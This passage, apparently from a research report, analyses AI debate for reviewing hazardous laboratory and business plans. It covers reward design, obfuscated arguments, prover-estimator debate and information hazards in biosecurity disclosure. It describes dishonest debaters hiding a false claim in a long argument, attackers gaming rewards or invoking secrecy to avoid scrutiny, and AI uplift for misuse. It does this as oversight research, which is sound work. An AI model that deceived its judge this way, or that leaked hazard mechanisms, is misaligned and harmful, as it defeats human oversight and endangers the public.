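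The reward therefore has to make agreement worthwhile. Suppose the attacker gains 1 point when a warning proves correct, loses *k* points when it proves wrong, and scores 0 for staying silent. A warning then raises the attacker's expected score only if its chance of proving correct is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, the threshold is 50%. For a hazard that could kill someone, *k* = 1/9 would be more sensible, because it lowers the threshold to 10%.

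This works badly if the judge's opinion decides which warnings count as correct. If a judge recognises a certain kind of real hazard only 40% of the time, an attacker facing *k* = 1 scores better by not reporting it. The penalty should apply only when a check refutes the warning, for example when an open sample of the mixture gives off no gas, and not when the judge is unconvinced. The attacker also needs a penalty for missing hazards in plans that experts have already assessed, because otherwise it can avoid every penalty by approving every plan.

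There is little evidence yet on how such rewards would work in training. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs and got results no better than without a critic, but they give few details. They also trained critics using the known answers to the mathematics problems. One critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but another, which had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. This may be because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too erratic to learn from. An attacker may therefore be able to identify a step as harmless and still have difficulty earning a reward for saying so.

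In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critics were free to agree. They caused few extra false alarms when the judge kept checking the solutions itself, but they had not been trained to win.

### A mistake that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail on an obfuscated argument, even when the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions in front of non-expert judges, dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments.

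Suppose the bottle in step 140 will burst. The attacker has learned from thousands of laboratory records that mixtures like this one tend to cause trouble, but it can't say exactly what will go wrong. The defender makes two claims:

1. The mixture will stay below 25°C overnight.
2. If it stays below 25°C, it will give off too little gas to burst the bottle.

If both were true, the bottle would be safe, so at least one must be false. The attacker considers each about equally likely to be the false one. Whichever it challenges, the defender can support that claim with two more of the same kind. Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show that a debater can continue this way indefinitely, with a single false claim hidden among the rest. After ten rounds of splitting every claim in two, there are 1,024 claims, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

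The judge checks 50 of these claims at random. The chance of hitting the false one is less than 5%, so the judge probably finds that all 50 are sound. The attacker can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. If the plan were safe, an honest defender might need an equally long argument, and a dishonest attacker could say the same thing about it, so the judge has almost no way to tell the two situations apart.

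Long plans provide plenty of material for such arguments. A plan with 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs of steps, and the danger may lie in a single pair, as with the mixture and the cap.

The problem is closely related to the expertise gap. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence may rest on experience with many similar cases, which debaters have no good way to convey. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

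They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably expose an error. The argument must either be short enough for the judge to check most of it or remain correct unless many of its claims are false.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of debate in which the honest opponent doesn't need to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides its main claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a claim the judge can decide directly. If the prover named the right direction, its reward is larger the further the estimate was from the truth.

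Suppose a prover defends a dangerous plan with 100 claims, and the estimator is sure that exactly one is false but has no idea which. The estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and still give the whole argument no chance of being right. To gain much, the prover has to find an estimate that is badly wrong. If it can't locate the false claim either, it will almost certainly pick a true one, for which 99% was only one point too low. The prover therefore gains little from hiding an error that it can't find itself.

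The method needs two main assumptions to accept a correct argument. The prover must be able to tell whether the smaller claims it makes are true, and the argument must be stable, so that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, suppose the answer to each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of changing. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument.

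For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. By contrast, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that when a conclusion requires all of *n* claims to be true, ρ equals *n*. The claim that all 200 steps of a plan are safe would therefore have a ρ of 200.

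That is a serious limitation for plan review, because people usually argue for a plan's safety step by step. Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, since it can't distinguish them from false ones. UK AISI, the British government institute whose researchers wrote the safety case discussed earlier, describes the method as safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones. The method might block most of a laboratory's long plans, including safe ones.

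The defender can sometimes make a more robust argument by changing the plan. Suppose technicians do all the work behind a shield that would contain any explosion. Someone gets hurt only if a step is dangerous and the shield fails. The conclusion can't change unless the claim about the shield is wrong, so ρ falls from 200 to 1 and the judge can concentrate on the shield. Giving each step its own safeguard would leave ρ at 200, because the definition allows a step and its safeguard to fail together, and one such joint failure would change the conclusion.

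*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a simpler method with the same requirement. The second debater can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the second debater picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. When the main claim is false, each pick has at least a one in ρ chance of landing on a false claim, even if the debater doesn't know which claims are false. With ρ = 4 and three levels of argument, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the error, and about 190 repetitions raise that chance to 95%.

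This newer method suits safety reviews better in one respect, because its guarantee holds for each question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that a dishonest prover will do badly on average, so the prover could still succeed with a plan that kills someone. UK AISI also restricts its own argument to settings where it would take many errors to cause serious harm. But the newer work also proves that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions but whose workings the debaters can't inspect. If an argument depends on 200 separate steps all being safe, new rules of this kind won't remove the need to check them.

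The estimator has to consider every combination of true and false claims, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round. One factor in the amount of computation rises from 64 for two claims to about a billion for ten. An early version of the prover-estimator paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the researchers later found and corrected the error.

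Neither method fully makes up for the judge's lack of expertise, because the judge still has to answer the final small question. UK AISI expects reliable human input to be one of the hardest parts of its argument to secure. It suggests letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

### Which of two experts to believe

A judge who can't settle a dispute by checking has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. The judge loses much of this evidence when both experts are copies of one AI model.

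Arguments remain useful where the judge can check them. Goldman also thought a novice who couldn't follow the substance might notice that one expert answered every objection while the other did not. With human experts, this may only mean that one is the better speaker. Two copies of a model start with the same ability, so a clear difference in their answers could be better evidence of which one is right. But training may have made the model better at one role than the other, and Liu and colleagues' results show how easily presentation can influence a verdict. If the debaters have to keep their reasons secret, the judge loses most of this evidence.

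Agreement from other experts is weak evidence if they are copies of the same model. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no support to his claims. Ten copies of one model are not quite as uniform, since they may give different answers, but they share blind spots, so a human specialist or another company's model would provide better evidence.

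Assessments of competence, such as academic qualifications or a model's score on a laboratory safety test, apply equally to both copies. A high score is a reason to take the model seriously on the subject, but it doesn't help the judge choose between the attacker and the defender.

Both debaters have the same interest in winning, so that interest gives the judge no obvious reason to trust one over the other. The judge can still consider whether the rules allowed the attacker to stay silent, and should also consider biases that the debaters share as copies of the same model. If the company that trained the model rewarded it for being agreeable, both may be reluctant to say that a plan should stop.

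Track records are the most promising of the five. Goldman points out that a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse takes place. Two copies share a general record, but a laboratory could keep separate records for the attacker and the defender and for different kinds of claim. It might find that the attacker's warnings about gas are usually right and its warnings about fire usually wrong. To keep these records, the laboratory has to learn what would have happened if it had carried out the plans it stopped, so it should safely test some of the disputed steps even after rejecting them.

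### What an undecided judge can do

A judge who is still unsure can ask for a test instead of picking a winner, and this is the best option when the test is quick and safe. Suppose the chance that the bottle is dangerous is 14%, and a technician leaves a small open sample of the mixture overnight. If a dangerous mixture would visibly give off gas 90% of the time and a safe one never would, seeing no gas lowers the chance to about 1.6%. But a small sample loses heat faster than a large batch, so it might never become hot enough to start a second reaction like the one at T2.

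Removing or changing the step makes sense when the plan can do without it. The technician could use a vented cap, so nobody would need to settle whether the mixture gives off enough gas to burst a sealed bottle. The judge should first find out what the step is for, because leaving out a step can be dangerous, as leaving out a treatment was in Flint. A dishonest attacker could also object to the step that keeps a plan safe.

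The judge needs an expert when the answer isn't in any reference and a test would be slow or dangerous. Experts are expensive, but the debate has narrowed the question, so the expert may need to examine only the disputed step and whatever interacts with it. The expert has to know this particular kind of hazard, since even CDC staff misjudged the anthrax spores. The expert should also form a view before reading the debaters' arguments. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch to the AI's. The same effect could protect an expert from a persuasive but wrong argument, though it could also make the expert slower to accept a good one.

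If the possible harm is severe and none of these options is available in time, the judge should refuse the plan. The main objection is that if every unresolved debate ends in refusal, an attacker can block any plan by making the dispute impossible to follow. But if unresolved debates ended in approval, the defender could get any plan approved in the same way. In training, the attacker should therefore get no reward for a refusal based only on the judge's uncertainty. In an actual review, the judge should say which claim is unsettled, so that the defender can return with a test result or a safer version of the step.

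## What an explanation of a hazard gives away

A hazard explanation that helps a non-expert judge can also help someone cause the harm on purpose. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

The definition covers only true information, so the honest debater's explanations are the ones to worry about. A false warning is of little use to someone planning harm, because the method it describes would not work. A warning the judge can test is more useful to that person than a vague one, because they can run the same tests.

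### Accidents and misuse

An accident hazard is a way for people to cause harm without meaning to, so explaining it mostly protects them. No one in the laboratory wants the capped bottle in step 140 to burst. Universities and regulators publish the dangers of liquid nitrogen so that people can avoid them.

A misuse hazard is a way to cause harm deliberately, and explaining it can amount to giving instructions. Suppose a company's plan for paying suppliers lets one employee change a supplier's bank details and also approve the next payment. An auditor who explains this to the finance director helps prevent theft, but if the auditor sends the same explanation to all staff before the company fixes the problem, employees could learn from it how to steal.

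Many plans carry a risk of both accident and attack. If a water company lets its engineers adjust pumps from home, an engineer could enter a harmful setting by mistake and an intruder could enter it on purpose. The same missing safeguard, such as a limit on the settings the system will accept, may allow both. The company can use an explanation that names this safeguard to fix the problem, but an intruder who reads it learns that the safeguard is missing.

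Some people fall between the two groups. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an online essay on biological risks, distinguish bad actors from careless ones, who may act on an idea without understanding or caring about the damage. Their example is a rabbit disease that began to spread in New Zealand in 1997, after officials had refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believe farmers smuggled it in. The farmers might have stopped if someone had explained the risks to them better, but a better explanation of the method would have helped them spread the disease.

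Most plans probably raise no serious question of misuse. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, describes two surveys of biomedical research by investigators at the US National Institutes of Health. In one, an initial screening of 3,444 project summaries flagged 2.9% as having possible harmful uses. In the other, reviewers flagged 1.6% of 734 projects as a more serious concern, then looked more closely and found none whose results someone could readily use to harm the public. These were legitimate research projects, and the plans that strangers submit to an AI system may include more dangerous ones. Still, judging by these figures, a debater can probably explain a hazard in full in most cases and should hold back only in exceptional ones.

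### What each part of an explanation reveals

The parts of a hazard explanation differ in how much they help someone who wants to cause harm. For the payment plan, in rising order of cost, they might look like this:

| What the explanation reveals | In the payment plan | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a danger exists | The plan could allow theft. | A reason to study the plan |
| Which step carries it | The problem lies in changing bank details. | A place to look |
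| The mechanism | One employee can change the details and approve the payment. | A method |
| The conditions that make it work | Which payments nobody else reviews | Fewer failed attempts |
| What would make it worse | How to take more money or delay discovery | A larger theft |

The judge needs to know how bad the harm could be but rarely needs to know how to make it worse. It is harder to leave out how the harm happens and under what conditions, because the judge uses those details to check the warning.

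Bostrom's categories help explain the order. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility, even a public one, because this narrows the search for a person who would otherwise have a vast number of ways to cause harm to look through. A highlight without an explanation can do this. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as the mechanism, that a skilled person can develop without further help. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or, often, the exact conditions.

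The order is only a rough guide, because the existence of a danger can be the most valuable secret. An expert interviewed in *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views on biosecurity from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that in the early 1940s governments guarded the fact that an atomic bomb was possible. Public concern about a weapon can also lead others to pursue it. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

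Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and argue that the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous to reveal. Suppose a project requires solving four separate problems, and someone who wants to misuse it has a 50% chance of solving each of three of them but only a 1% chance of solving the fourth. The chance of solving all four is about 0.13%. If a debater explains how to solve one of the easier problems, the chance doubles to 0.25%. If the debater explains how to solve the hardest one, it rises to 12.5%. A debater who doesn't know which problems other people find hard can't tell which explanation is more dangerous.

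The danger of revealing something can also change after the debate is over. Another of the experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours recalls that a 2004 US National Academies report favoured making the genetic sequences of pathogens public, because the benefit to research seemed greater than the risk. The expert thinks the benefit no longer outweighs the risk now that DNA synthesis is more accessible.

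### Who learns it

The judge is the first to receive the explanation, so the risk depends partly on who the judge is. A single employee who reviews plans for a company poses little risk, but a developer that hires thousands of people online to judge debates has little idea who they are. If the judge is an AI model, the risk comes from whoever can read its inputs or question it afterwards.

The plan's author usually has to hear the explanation too, in order to correct the step. A reviewer wants this when the danger is accidental, but if the author disguised the step deliberately, a detailed rejection shows them which part of the disguise failed. A rejection without reasons still reveals something. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and investigate it further.

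Debates also leave transcripts, which auditors, researchers and engineers may read for years. An archive of ten thousand transcripts could contain most of the information about a hazard, even though any one of them might contain only a small part. Crawford and colleagues add that some readers may pass information on without intending to misuse it, because their job rewards sharing it or because they tend to underestimate risks.

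Finally, later AI models may learn from the debates. In training, a debater learns to repeat the kinds of argument that won, and a developer may reuse the transcripts as ordinary training text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists removing pathogen data from training material among the safeguards against biological misuse. Training on detailed explanations of biological hazards could put some of that knowledge back. If the developer releases the model for download, users may be able to remove the safeguards that stop it from sharing that knowledge.

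### Why debaters have reason to reveal too much

Debate rewards the honest debater for convincing the judge. Suppose a class-level reason, which names only the general kind of hazard, convinces the judge 60% of the time, and a full account of the mechanism convinces the judge 80% of the time. A debater whose reward depends only on the verdict will give the full account, even if the expected harm from a leak is greater than the benefit of a better verdict, because that harm falls on someone else.

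The defender can add to the pressure by demanding details. If the attacker says only that two ingredients are incompatible, the defender can object that the attacker hasn't said what they do to each other. This objection is fair when the warning is false, because it exposes a bluff, but an attacker whose warning is true has to reveal more or risk losing. The defender loses nothing by asking, and a defender of a dangerous plan can ask every time.

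Debate is efficient because it narrows a disagreement to a small claim the judge can check, but this narrowing can also make the explanation more useful to a misuser. In a hazardous plan, that claim may be about a temperature, a quantity or a waiting time, which is also the detail a misuser would have most trouble finding.

However, narrowing the dispute also limits how much the debate reveals. The judge sees only the few contested details, and a defender can end the disclosure early by conceding.

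This argument follows from the rules of debate, not from experiments. The studies described earlier did not measure leaks because they used stories, science questions, code and puzzles, in which a leak would have harmed nobody. The nearest evidence comes from science, where Lewis and colleagues observe that the people who produce hazardous information may have different incentives from those who try to reduce the risk. Funders increasingly require researchers to share their data, and universities seldom give researchers permanent posts for work they chose not to publish. Some funders also ask researchers to consider misuse, but few procedures exist to help them.

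### Three decisions about publication

Lewis and colleagues examine three cases in which scientists had to decide how much of a dangerous result to reveal. Like debate judges, the reviewers in these cases had to weigh the value of an explanation against the harm it might do.

In 2001, Australian researchers working on the control of mouse populations published a result about mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. This raised the worry that someone might apply the result to smallpox. The researchers and the journal's editors knew the virology but lacked expertise in security. According to Holtcamp, they could not fully assess the risk of misuse because they had no access to classified information about the spread of smallpox stocks and knowledge.

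The researchers withheld nothing important. The Australian government accepted publication largely because another group might otherwise do similar work without realising it could create a much more dangerous virus. The government was therefore worried mainly about accidents, while critics thought the paper gave instructions for misuse. Some experts later said the paper helped by prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Other scientists at the researchers' institution thought the result had been predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment.

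The second decision involved two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed in 2011. Its members had security clearance and could read both manuscripts in full. All 23 voted that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not legally enforce this recommendation, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes, but the journals and researchers agreed. *Science*, one of the two journals, insisted that the government first produce a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

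The plan never worked. Ken Berns, a board member quoted by Holtcamp, said that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency would take on the job. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, US policy since 1985 had allowed only open publication or classification, and it was too late to classify work that researchers had done in ordinary laboratories.

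In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers with more information about how the viruses spread, and concluded that the work was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge, reports in *H5N1*, an account of the review, that the board voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of the other. Both papers appeared that year. Even cleared reviewers with complete manuscripts had therefore changed their assessment after a few months, partly because they had at first lacked relevant facts.

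In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H, and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They asked to publish without its genetic sequence. The journal agreed and, according to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, argued that releasing the sequence would be irresponsible until countermeasures were available.

Without the sequence, few other groups could work on a countermeasure or check the claim. Other laboratories that later received the discoverers' strains contradicted both main findings. They found that the toxin was less unusual than reported and that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. The claim that had made secrecy seem necessary was wrong, and secrecy had helped the error survive. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can get in the way of assessing a risk.

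None of these outcomes shows that publication was safe. Nobody can count the people who secretly learned something from a paper, and the harm might come decades later. The cases give better evidence about the reviewers. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* observes that without extraordinary insight into a person's plans, it is hard to know how they might misuse a piece of knowledge. An AI debater would have the same difficulty when deciding how much to reveal.

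### The case against secrecy

Critics of secrecy argue that it keeps mistakes from being found. One of the 11 experts who answered 80,000 Hours suspects that influential people in biosecurity have made severe errors in their accounts of the main threats, but says outsiders can't find those errors because they lack the information. On other subjects, where the expert could check the same people's reasoning, the expert concluded that "their error rate is not low enough" to justify so much trust. The toxin case is a documented example of the kind of error the expert suspects.

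Secrecy also keeps out people who could hear about a plan by chance and notice a danger that insiders had missed. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student in the early 1970s who mentioned her laboratory's plans for a virus experiment to people outside it. A scientist outside the laboratory objected, and its members realised that they had not fully thought through the dangers.

Withholding information about a hazard may also keep it from the people responsible for stopping harm. Another expert complains that companies have to decide which orders for synthetic DNA are dangerous, but the US government tells them only some of the sequences it is worried about. The screeners are then like a judge who has to rule on step 140 while the only debater who understands the chemistry keeps quiet.

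The third objection is that secrecy makes people defer, because someone who cannot hear the reasons for a warning must either ignore it or trust the person who gives it. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz arguing that access to secrets brings status and power, so insiders have a personal interest in keeping them. The expert who worried about hidden errors says that a few people in biosecurity have used concern about information hazards to gain a lot of influence.

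In a debate, an attacker could avoid giving its reasons by claiming that they are too dangerous to share. The judge would then have only a highlighted step and the attacker's word that it is dangerous. If such claims often succeeded, dishonest attackers would learn to make them during training.

Secrecy can cause misunderstandings even when those keeping the secret act in good faith. Ehrlich describes how the closed H5N1 review led to false assumptions, inaccurate leaks and criticism from people who probably had not read the papers. Board members could not correct any of it without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

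Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the study of the three cases, wrote in a reply to Crawford and colleagues that people in biosecurity often keep quiet for reasons other than preventing misuse. Many subjects are politically delicate, and a clumsy public remark can alienate officials whose help a researcher needs. That may be a good reason for tact, but a debater should not be able to present it as an information hazard.

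On the other side, one expert would make information public only when absolutely necessary to reach the intended audience, and would be careful even with broad categories of threat. Another is irritated by colleagues who respond to an alarming paper by writing another that explains how to misuse it. A third thinks people underestimate bad actors and wants open discussion of threats, but without recipes or very specific ideas. The 11 answers are not a representative sample, but they show that experienced people disagree about how much to disclose.

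An important disagreement is about who could use the information. One advocate of openness argues that people with the skill to exploit a weakness can already read the scientific literature, and that people without it would find it very hard to act on what they learned. Lewis and colleagues accept a similar argument when the likely misusers are few and sophisticated. But when the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, many of them might not discover even an easily found fact without help.

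AI makes a novice's lack of skill less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They also report that AI systems can supply some of the practical know-how that people normally gain only through laboratory work. A short explanation might therefore be enough for a novice who can ask an AI system for the rest, although obtaining materials and carrying out the work would still be difficult.

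The critics are most convincing about accident hazards, for which secrecy offers little protection and may leave people in danger. For misuse hazards, much of the dispute is about making information public. Even the most cautious experts would share the information with people who need it in order to act, and the judge is one of them. It is much less clear whether the plan's author, the readers of the transcript and later models need to know as much as the judge.

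### What researchers cannot publish about AI and biology

Information hazards also make it hard to find out how dangerous an AI system's explanation would be. The most direct method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI system and without it, for example with only an internet search. If the task were to make a biological weapon, running the study or publishing its results could break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons.

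Researchers often use harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, these include making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found that AI gave little or no help, and the differences were generally not statistically significant. A later study found that a system without the usual safeguards helped substantially with tasks meant to resemble part of acquiring a weapon. A harmless substitute can mislead in either direction, since it may leave out the hardest part of the real task or include difficulties that a misuser could avoid.

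Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. Bengio and colleagues report that some evaluations of biological and chemical risk give few details and that developers withhold others entirely. Much of the relevant information about governments' use of AI is classified. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Readers often have to trust the company's summary when judging whether those precautions were excessive or inadequate.

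Research on debate has the same problem. The test with hidden hazards proposed earlier would use published accident reports, so it could show whether explanations help non-experts recognise accident hazards. Its results would apply less to plans designed to cause harm, where an honest debater may have to leave out the mechanism. Researchers could test those plans in private, but then few people could check whether the specialists had labelled them correctly or whether the judges had understood the warnings.

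## Ways to inform the judge while disclosing less

An attacker can disclose less by leaving details out of its explanation, though this makes the warning harder to test. It can also give the full explanation to fewer people, but then everyone else has to trust those people.

The payment plan described earlier, which lets one employee both change a supplier's bank details and approve the next payment, is a safe example because auditors everywhere know about this hazard. Suppose, though, that the mechanism were worth keeping secret.

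### General reasons and harmless comparisons

With a class-level reason, the attacker tells the judge only that the step lacks a standard safeguard against payment fraud. The judge can look up a published list of such safeguards and ask the defender which ones the plan includes. But the judge doesn't learn what conditions would make theft possible, so the judge may accept a reason that is generally true but doesn't apply to this plan. For example, the company's bank might already require a second signature, and the judge would not know to ask about it.

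A class-level reason hides little when the subject is familiar. A judge who compares the payment plan with the list will probably work out how the theft would happen. Such a reason hides more when filling in the mechanism takes specialist knowledge, but a non-expert judge then has less to test.

OpenAI already trains its models to answer some questions at this level of generality. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company introduced with GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to answer or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The newer training looks at the answer instead. A model may answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something safer. One scoring model rates the answer's safety from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness on the same scale,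 and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is.

A developer could reward debaters similarly, replacing helpfulness with success in convincing the judge. In the earlier example, a class-level reason convinced the judge 60% of the time and a full account of the mechanism 80% of the time. If the class-level reason scores 1 for safety and the full account scores 0.5, the attacker's expected reward is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so it does better by withholding the mechanism. For an accident hazard that nobody could misuse, both would score 1 for safety, and the attacker would do better by giving the full account. However, the scoring model has to identify which details are dangerous, which takes much the same expertise as recognising the hazard.

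Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an older model, o3, on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Of the answers that broke the safety rules, 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's posed a moderate or high risk of harm. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so a controlled comparison where only that training differed is better evidence. In that comparison, the answers to the biology prompts were about equally safe, and the new training method made them roughly half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. This suggests that a general answer can be more useful than a refusal without being more dangerous. It doesn't show that a reader could use a general answer to tell a true warning from a false one, because the scores measured how well an answer served the person who asked.

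The attacker could also describe a harmless situation with the same structure. For the payment plan, it might describe a cinema where the person who sells the tickets also counts the unsold ones. Most people can easily see how the takings could go missing. They can check the reasoning in the story, but not whether the plan resembles the cinema. If the judge works out that one employee does both of the corresponding jobs in the plan, the attacker has disclosed the mechanism anyway. Otherwise, the judge has to take the resemblance on trust, and a dishonest attacker can invent a worrying comparison for any step.

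A comparison is more useful for telling the judge what kind of fault to look for, such as two permissions that are dangerous only when combined. The judge can then ask the defender who holds each permission. This still reveals part of the mechanism, but not which payments would escape notice.

Lewis and colleagues mention that another way to limit disclosure is to write in jargon that professional scientists can easily interpret. In a debate, this would exclude the judge first, because the judge lacks the expertise to understand the jargon.

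### Matches against an official list

Governments keep lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment that people need permission to use or export. An attacker can tell the judge that an item in the plan is on one of these lists and name the entry. The judge can confirm this in a minute. Because the list is public, the warning reveals almost nothing beyond the fact that this step matters.

A match doesn't show the judge whether the step is dangerous. Anthrax is on the US government's list of controlled agents, and the CDC laboratory that mishandled it in 2014 was allowed to work with it. The mistake was in the treatment and waiting times, which no list of organisms covers. A match does give a non-expert a good reason to ask whether the laboratory has the required permit.

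Absence from a list is even weaker evidence. Lewis and colleagues point out that American policy on risky research covered only certain experiments on listed organisms, and that work outside those limits could easily produce hazardous information. The ingredients in the capped bottle might not be on any list, since most laboratory accidents involve ordinary materials.

Some lists would be useful to someone planning harm because they include little-known threats. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use such a list without showing it to anyone. The system, SecureDNA, checks orders sent to companies that make DNA. Customers also want privacy, since an order may be a trade secret.

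The system uses a secret key to convert short pieces of the order into codes. The designers split the key among several computers so that none holds all of it. A database contains codes made in the same way from hazardous pieces. The database looks for identical codes and returns a decision, but it does not receive the order in readable form or show the company its list. It also signs a dated record that the check took place. The list covers organisms and toxins under American, European, Chinese and other international export controls, and other viruses that could harm people.

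Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 anonymised pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. More than 99% passed. The system denied 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a hazard on the list. This is good evidence that the system rarely blocks harmless orders. The test doesn't measure how many hazards it would miss, because the researchers didn't mix disguised dangerous orders in with the real ones.

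Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found design weaknesses and concluded that sound cryptography is not enough by itself. Version 1.1.0 has since fixed the main weakness. When the researchers raised the weaknesses with SecureDNA's team, the team replied that keeping the list of hazards secret was not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team said secrecy matters mainly for the few discovered recently. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, and note that a much simpler system would do if it were not.

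In a debate, an attacker could submit a disputed item to a service like this and show the judge the signed result. The judge would learn that the item matched a hazard but not why it is hazardous. The judge would have to trust the people who compiled the list, but would not have to trust the attacker, because the attacker could not forge the signature.

### A judge with clearance

The attacker can give a full explanation to a cleared judge, a person vetted to receive hazardous detail under rules that limit its spread. The cleared judge hears the debate in private and returns only a verdict, perhaps with a change the plan needs. The ordinary reviewer cannot check the reasons for the verdict, but can check who the cleared judge is, how often that person's past verdicts proved right, and whether both debaters were heard.

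Scientists recently set up a similar arrangement for research data. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four DNA companies to test and improve their screening software. They left some of their data and code out of the paper, published in *Science*, because it could have helped someone defeat the screening.

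Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how other researchers can obtain the missing material. They apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, and state who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS holds the material in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, and successful applicants must sign agreements that include a promise not to share it. IBBIS can release material to everyone if the risk declines, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to close.

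The reviewers of H5N1 research in 2011 wanted an arrangement like this, but no agency would run it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, and *Science* accepted the arrangement before publishing. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard. Microsoft's account describes the programme's rules but not how well they have worked.

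In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose extending the idea by making access also depend on how risky each tool is.

A cleared judge could disclose even less than IBBIS does. IBBIS gives its material to researchers who have to work with it, so each approved applicant is another person who might leak it. A cleared judge can hear many explanations without passing any of them on. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes why the number of people matters. One expert RAND consulted warned that once a government has been given information, it is very difficult to control where it goes next, even if the government promises to share it only with people who need it.

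Verdicts can leak information too. Someone could submit many slightly different versions of a plan and learn from the verdicts which changes matter. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers could in principle narrow a million to one. The reviewer should therefore limit how often the same person can resubmit a plan. SecureDNA limits the rate of queries to its database for the same reason.

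A security check shows that a judge is unlikely to leak a secret, but a cleared judge without the relevant expertise still needs a full hazard explanation, references and time to check them. An isolated AI model could judge the debates instead if its operator deleted each one afterwards, and it would be much cheaper than a person. But if it came from the same developer as the debaters, it might have the same blind spots, and nobody would see the debates it judged wrongly.

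### Transcripts kept out of training

A developer can let the judge hear everything and restrict how the transcript is used afterwards. The judge can then test the explanation in full, so the verdict should be as good as in an open debate. However, researchers cannot study the transcript freely, and the developer cannot train later models on it.

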